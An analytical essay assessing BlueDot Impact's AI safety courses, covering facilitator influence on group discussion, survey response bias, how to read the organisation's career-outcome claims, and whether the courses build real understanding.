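Votes don't distinguish what participants know from what they think. One suggestion after the 2021 course was that participants should state an explicit position and work out from first principles why someone would or would not hold it. A facilitator can also ask whether a claim comes from the reading or is the speaker's own guess. If someone says AI will automate most research within five years, for example, the group could list the evidence for recent progress separately from the assumption that progress will continue at the same rate.

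The courses have done less to examine objections to their own premise. One person who worked through the early curriculum wished it had more arguments against the classic case for AI risk. An organiser who used BlueDot's materials with about nine students in Christchurch, New Zealand, thought the readings spent too little time on why AI safety matters, probably because BlueDot's applicants already believed it did. In a group that already agrees, members may all follow the code of conduct and still never hear a good objection.

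### How much a facilitator's opinion counts

Facilitators can change what a group thinks just by giving an opinion. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested this on 107 students choosing the coursework for their own politics class. The students discussed the options in groups of about five and then took a binding vote. Some moderators stayed neutral, while others argued for a randomly assigned option.

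With neutral moderators, 17% of students voted to replace two of three short papers with a long final paper. When moderators argued for the final paper, support rose by about 20 percentage points. Moderators who argued for an unpopular exam format reduced support for the popular format by about the same amount.

The moderators changed the students' preferences even though the students had stated them before the discussion. BlueDot's practice of having people vote or write first may therefore help them notice when they change their minds, but it probably does not protect them from a facilitator's influence.

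BlueDot participants may be harder to sway because they spend hours reading before they meet. But they meet the same facilitator for weeks, and BlueDot presents that person as an expert. Spada and Vreeland cite a laboratory experiment in which moderators who seemed more expert had more influence.

It is reasonable to give weight to the opinion of someone who knows more, and the moderators in the experiment gave reasons as well as opinions, so some students may have been persuaded by a good argument. But BlueDot selects facilitators for commitment to its mission as well as for knowledge. They may be reliable guides to how a training method works, but their shared belief that AI is very dangerous is weak evidence that it is, because people who doubt this are less likely to apply or be chosen.

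One remedy is for the facilitator to stay neutral. The Open University's *The facilitator's role* describes a facilitator as a "neutral servant of the group" who does not contribute or evaluate ideas. Strict neutrality would waste the expertise that BlueDot pays for and leave factual mistakes uncorrected. A better rule would be for facilitators to correct errors freely but give opinions late, label them as opinions and explain the best case against them.

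Chris's advice to write out answers before the session creates a similar risk. Prepared answers help facilitators spot mistakes and challenge them constructively. But on an open question, such as which defence against pandemics deserves the most money, facilitators may praise whoever comes closest to the answer they prepared. Chris puts "correct" in quotation marks and recommends refining the answers after the session. Facilitators could also prepare a second answer, one that a well-informed person who disagreed with the first would give.

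### Why people may keep doubts to themselves

In the survey after the summer 2021 course, about 83% of respondents felt comfortable contributing to discussions, about 11% felt they could "kind of" contribute and about 2% felt they could not. Some thought they knew less than the others or were more junior, and some struggled with the language. These numbers may overstate how comfortable participants felt, because only 83 of the 168 answered, and people who felt out of place were probably more likely to leave early.

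In Christchurch, students tended to stay within their existing social groups, which made them less willing to share views they were unsure of. The organiser concluded that it would have helped to hold an introductory pizza evening and to tell people more clearly that it was fine to be wrong. Chris gives participants a link for anonymous feedback after sessions. This can reveal that someone felt unable to speak, but anonymous votes during the session would be better for raising objections while the group is still discussing the question.

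Participants may be more cautious about voicing doubts because facilitators also act as talent scouts. A participant who hopes for an introduction to an employer has a reason to sound convinced that AI risk is serious, especially in front of the facilitator who might make it. Under its older data-sharing policy, BlueDot asked permission before passing on application data and promised that employers would use it only in an applicant's favour. Those protections do not cover a facilitator's own impression of someone who spent five weeks raising objections. BlueDot could tell facilitators to recommend people for the quality of their reasoning, whatever their conclusions, and tell participants that it has done so.

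## What participants gain, and whether it amounts to understanding

BlueDot has published a fair amount about participants' satisfaction, career intentions and career moves, but very little about how well they understand the subject. These are separate outcomes, because people can enjoy a course, plan a career around it and even get a job in the field without understanding the subject well, or understand it well and decide to do something else.

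### Satisfaction and career intentions

The survey after the summer 2021 course is still the most detailed public record of what participants thought. Respondents said they were very likely to recommend the course (8.51 out of 10) and rated every part above 7 except the exercises and the projects. Projects scored 6.55, and most of the low scores came from people who had not finished a project.

These are good scores, but only 83 of the 168 people admitted gave them. At least 37 of the roughly 120 regular attendees did not answer, and people who left early probably didn't either.

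The survey also asked participants how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety, and how likely they had been before the course. The average rose from 57.5% to 68.0%. The organisers asked for both numbers after the course, rather than taking the first from application forms, because applicants have a reason to exaggerate their interest. But people who have just spent seven weeks on a course may also underestimate how interested they were before it.

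The average rise also covers only the 83 of 168 admitted people who answered. If the other 85 did not change, the average rise for everyone admitted was 10.5 × 83/168, or about 5.2 percentage points. The true figure could be lower, since some people who left may have lost interest.

A fall in interest can be a good outcome. One participant had wondered about AI safety for five years and concluded that it was not the right career. That conclusion lowers the average interest, but it saves the participant several more years of wondering.

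### Career moves

The best evidence on careers comes from the 2022 alignment course. BlueDot Impact used applications, online profiles and an alumni survey to compare what people were doing when they applied with what they were doing two years later. Of the 342 people offered a place, 18 were working on AI safety when they applied, and 123 (36%) were by 2024.

BlueDot says that 85 of the 105 additional people already wanted to work in AI safety, and that the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied. BlueDot believes that "most of the 20" would be doing something else without the course, but in its conclusion it makes this claim about all 20.

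The difference affects how cost-effective the course looks. It cost about £440 per student, or roughly £150,000 in total. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105, £7,500 for each of the 20, and nearly £14,000 each if the course redirected only 11 people. Even £14,000 may be a good price for redirecting a whole career. But which figure is right depends on how BlueDot itself interpreted old career plans and survey answers.

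BlueDot also did not track attendance in 2022, so some of the 123 may barely have taken the course. ChatGPT came out between the two measurements, and by 2024 there were many more jobs in AI safety, so some of these people would surely have found one without the course.

BlueDot's later claims are larger and less detailed. In 2025 it wrote that around 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 people it had trained worked in high-impact jobs. In late 2026 it advertised that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course".

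| Published | Claim | What BlueDot leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 36% of people admitted in 2022 worked on AI safety two years later | Who attended, and how many answered the alumni survey |
| 2025 | About 20% of everyone trained worked in high-impact jobs | Which jobs count, and who already had one |
| 2026 | 25% of graduates land impactful roles within six months | Which roles count, who counts as a graduate, and how many people BlueDot followed up |

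These percentages cannot show a trend, because each measures something different. The 2025 claim also looks odd next to BlueDot Impact's estimate, later that year, that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety. Either BlueDot's alumni were close to half the field, or many of the 1,000 jobs were in something else, such as biosecurity or other work at AI companies.

BlueDot also names employers of its alumni, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. This shows that its courses reach people these organisations want to hire, but not that the courses got them hired. In its 2024 appeal to donors, BlueDot said it had trained technical staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, so some alumni already worked at such companies when they enrolled.

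### What would have happened without the course

The counterfactual effect of a course is the difference between what happened to participants and what would have happened without it. Suppose a software engineer takes a BlueDot course and then joins a safety team. If she would have applied anyway, the course may have saved her time but did not bring her into the field. If she would not have applied, but the team would have hired someone equally good, the course changed her career but did not improve the team.

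BlueDot has not published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take its courses. None of the 17 AI safety training programmes examined in 2026, including BlueDot, had done so. The course's organisers have conceded that people enrol because they are already interested, and concluded that nobody can know which of the participants' later steps the course caused.

That is too pessimistic, because BlueDot could compare applicants who narrowly get a place with those who narrowly miss one. The two groups are probably much alike, and BlueDot could check how many people in each work on AI safety 18 months later, using mostly public information. It should have plenty of rejected applicants to follow. In 2024, an application that came through LinkedIn advertising cost BlueDot £76 and an accepted one cost £228, so it accepted about a third of those applications.

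Such a comparison would measure the effect on borderline applicants but show little about the strongest, who may do most of the valuable work later and are also the most likely to have entered the field without the course. A single round might be too small to reveal a modest effect. People who run similar programmes also argue that AI is moving too fast to use a round for an experiment. This is a reasonable objection to assigning places at random, but looking up what past applicants did next would not disrupt any course.

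In 2023 BlueDot's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. The results give a rough outside check on how much the course influences careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), an essay by a member of the team that ran the survey, reports that university groups came first, with 82 mentions (25%), and that the online AI Safety Fundamentals course had five (2%).

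This result is weaker evidence against BlueDot than it seems, because the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when the online course had run only a few times. Some university groups also taught BlueDot's curriculum. Adam Kaufman, now at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, joined a reading group at Harvard that used it. In the essay he credits the people he met there, so a survey would count him under university groups.

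In other cases, the course seems to have been a minor step. Ryan Kidd, who directs the research fellowship MATS, took an early round of the course, but it is not among the seven important influences on his career that he names, which include a book, a workshop and a university group. The survey's respondents were also not a random sample, since Coefficient Giving found some of them through field-building organisations. The essay still presents such programmes, including BlueDot's, as very effective. The survey supports that view more for field-building in general than for BlueDot's courses in particular.

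### Has BlueDot tested understanding?

After the 2021 course, the organisers suggested a survey of how well participants understood different concepts. BlueDot later did something similar, but has not published results that could show whether participants gain understanding.

In June 2024 BlueDot Impact added comprehension exercises to each week's reading, and participants marked their own answers. Jones (2024) drew on these exercises, interviews, facilitators' comments and projects in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*. He concluded that participants picked up knowledge "very well", and most of those interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques.

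Recalling the gist is a modest standard, because someone may remember that human feedback can teach a model to sound right without being right, but be unable to say when this would happen or how to detect it. BlueDot has not published scores from before the course, so it is unclear how much of this participants already knew.

Jones was less impressed by their skills, which he rated "okay, but not excellent". He thought the discussions helped with critical thinking only indirectly, and that most people's research taste, their ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones, went from poor to okay. His judgement about critical thinking matters most here, because that is the skill a discussion group should be best at teaching.

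Projects come closest to a test of understanding, since other people judge them. The share of participants who submitted one rose from 17% in the February 2023 round to 50% in June 2024. Judges rated 56% of the June submissions as high-quality, so 28% of all participants produced a high-quality project, up from 15% in March. BlueDot began recruiting judges more formally for the June round, which may explain some of the improvement. A good project may also reflect what the participant could already do before the course.

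BlueDot could easily run a better test. It starts new rounds often, so it could give the same questions to people who have just finished and to accepted applicants who are about to begin. Some questions could have right answers, and others could ask for the best argument against the respondent's own view, graded by markers who don't know which group wrote it. A month's wait would be long enough to compare the groups' understanding, though not their careers.

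### Is a short course too shallow?

There is little published criticism of BlueDot's discussion format. Most recent criticism is about how training programmes measure their results or whom the field should recruit. Objections to the course itself date mainly from its early years and come mainly from participants and facilitators.

The self-taught researchers who doubted that serious people needed a course were partly right. One participant in 2021 expected to have read most of the texts eventually, but said the course led them to read the best ones months or years sooner. Another would have spent a year or two reading papers occasionally, with less idea of which ones mattered. The course saves people like these time, which is useful, but less so than giving them an ability they would otherwise lack.

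A more serious worry is that a survey course leaves participants with only surface knowledge. After seven weeks in 2021, participants were often still confused about central topics in the curriculum: the distinction between inner and outer alignment, mesa-optimisers (trained systems that pursue goals of their own), and two proposals for supervising advanced AI (debate and iterated amplification). One participant still did not know enough to form intelligent opinions on some questions.

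BlueDot responded to some of this, and by March 2024 participants were practising the inner/outer distinction on real cases. But it also dropped the week on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals. This was reasonable because most beginners would get little from one week on such an abstract subject, but it left less material on the deepest problems. A facilitator on the June 2024 course similarly complained that the techniques taught there did not help people see how to solve the fundamental problems of alignment.

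The organisers reply that an introductory course should not try to produce experts. Machine learning takes weeks or months of full-time work to learn, while their course took five hours a week for eight weeks. They thought the course should give people who already had useful skills a picture of the field, and show others which skills they lacked.

That is a sensible aim, and some participants say the course achieved it for them. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer writes that the course filled many gaps and left "at least a working map" of unfamiliar parts of the field. The unit on mechanistic interpretability then changed what the engineer was working on. A map is a reasonable result from 30 hours, and is a problem only if graduates, employers or BlueDot mistake it for expertise.

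### Are there enough jobs and mentors?

BlueDot believes that AI safety needs 100,000 full-time workers by 2030, about 50 times its 2025 estimate of the field's size. Critics of the talent pipeline say the field is short of experienced mentors, managers and founders, and that more beginners will not fix this. By one estimate, research fellowships alone would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026.

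People may already be waiting for jobs in AI safety. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 participants and alumni of nine advanced fellowships, not including BlueDot's courses. Its preliminary result is that around 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, but over 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship. If some of the field's best-prepared newcomers need a second fellowship, people coming out of the 25-hour AGI Strategy course will often struggle to find a job.

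Employers still compete for the few people who can work on hard problems with little supervision. A field can be short of such people even when it has too many applicants. An introductory course eases the shortage only if enough of its graduates eventually learn to work this way.

BlueDot advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from open jobs. This advice suits an experienced founder better than a recent graduate who needs a salary and a supervisor.

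AI may also reduce the demand for new researchers. One reader of the Coefficient Giving essay guessed that about half the people who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Someone replied that research accounts for very little of the impact people in AI safety have. A separate question was whether field-building makes less sense if powerful AI is close. The answer was that many newcomers do useful work within a year, which is much less reassuring about people who first need a degree than about those who can move quickly.

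Another reader asked what people give up when they switch to AI safety after, say, ten years of feeding the homeless. BlueDot counts such a move as a gain in its career figures and leaves out the work the person stopped doing.

### Do groups persuade people socially?

Of the 83 respondents to the 2021 survey, 42% said they had become more concerned about AI risk, 5% said they had become less concerned, and 49% reported no change. The rest were unsure.

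The imbalance does not prove that groups pressured people, because good arguments for a true conclusion would produce the same pattern. Participants who became more concerned cited reasons such as the variety of ways AI could cause harm and the lack of convincing solutions. Those who became less concerned thought they understood the subject better and had noticed how much researchers disagreed.

Still, the organisers wanted some social influence. They thought it helped participants to meet real people who took the risks seriously, because this made the ideas seem less like science fiction. Kaufman similarly says that being around clever people at Harvard who planned careers in AI safety was "probably necessary" for him to consider one seriously.

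Someone whose friends all laugh at an idea may never examine it. A sympathetic group can correct this bias by giving them a chance to consider it, but it can also make a bad argument feel respectable.

BlueDot's measure of success makes it harder to tell whether participants understood the material. In 2024 Jones listed it as a failure when participants did not grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought they should be motivated to work on. Some of these participants probably had misunderstood, but others may have understood the case and rejected it. A course that wants independent thinkers should be able to distinguish the two groups.

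The organisers considered a separate programme to weigh the arguments for and against AI safety being important. *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025), an Into AI Safety podcast interview with a BlueDot staff member, covers the organisation's attempts to reduce echo chambers, elitism and exclusion. A simple check would be to have some people do the reading without a group. If they became just as concerned, most of the persuasion would be coming from the texts.

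The opposite fear was that an early course on AGI would inspire people to build it. BlueDot could have checked whether this had happened to its 2022 alumni, but it reported only how many had gone into safety. A list of employers cannot show this, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ people to make AI more capable as well as people to make it safer. A count of alumni in each kind of role would be more useful.

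### Projects, grants and career support

BlueDot Impact says on a job board that "training alone isn't enough". In addition to its discussion groups, it now gives grants, runs in-person programmes and helps selected people find jobs or start organisations.

Projects are the most direct answer to the complaint about depth, because people have to use what they have learned. The early versions had problems, and BlueDot Impact called its project phase in February 2023 "totally unstructured and not helpful". In the June 2024 round, participants had 20 hours, which some found too short for anything substantial. They also got stuck on programming problems, and the others in their group often lacked the expertise to help. The current Technical AI Safety Project Sprint, according to BlueDot Impact, includes weekly mentoring from an AI safety expert. That addresses the lack of expertise, though the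 sprint's 30 hours are still less than one working week.

BlueDot's Career Transition Grants provide $20,000 to $200,000 so that people can leave their jobs and move into the field. For someone who understands the problem but can't afford to quit, a grant may matter more than another course. If BlueDot had spent all $12.6 million of its grant money this way, it would have funded between 63 and 630 people, compared with the more than 10,000 who have taken its courses.

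BlueDot gives some of its most intensive help to people who need the least teaching. The early AGI Strategy rounds attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million. BlueDot invited a handful of them to in-person "incubator weeks", where it helped them improve their ideas and start AI safety companies. This may be an excellent use of money, but any success these founders have will be weak evidence that two-hour discussions teach people to think well about AI.

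The extra support therefore resolves the concern about shallowness only for the minority who receive it. By offering it, the organisers also concede that a discussion course is rarely enough to turn a newcomer into a contributor, though they never claimed it was. The support will also make BlueDot's results harder to interpret, because when someone takes a course, receives a grant, attends an in-person programme and then gets a job, a single placement rate cannot show which of these helped. BlueDot could report separate figures for people who only took a course, which would be the most informative about the discussion groups.
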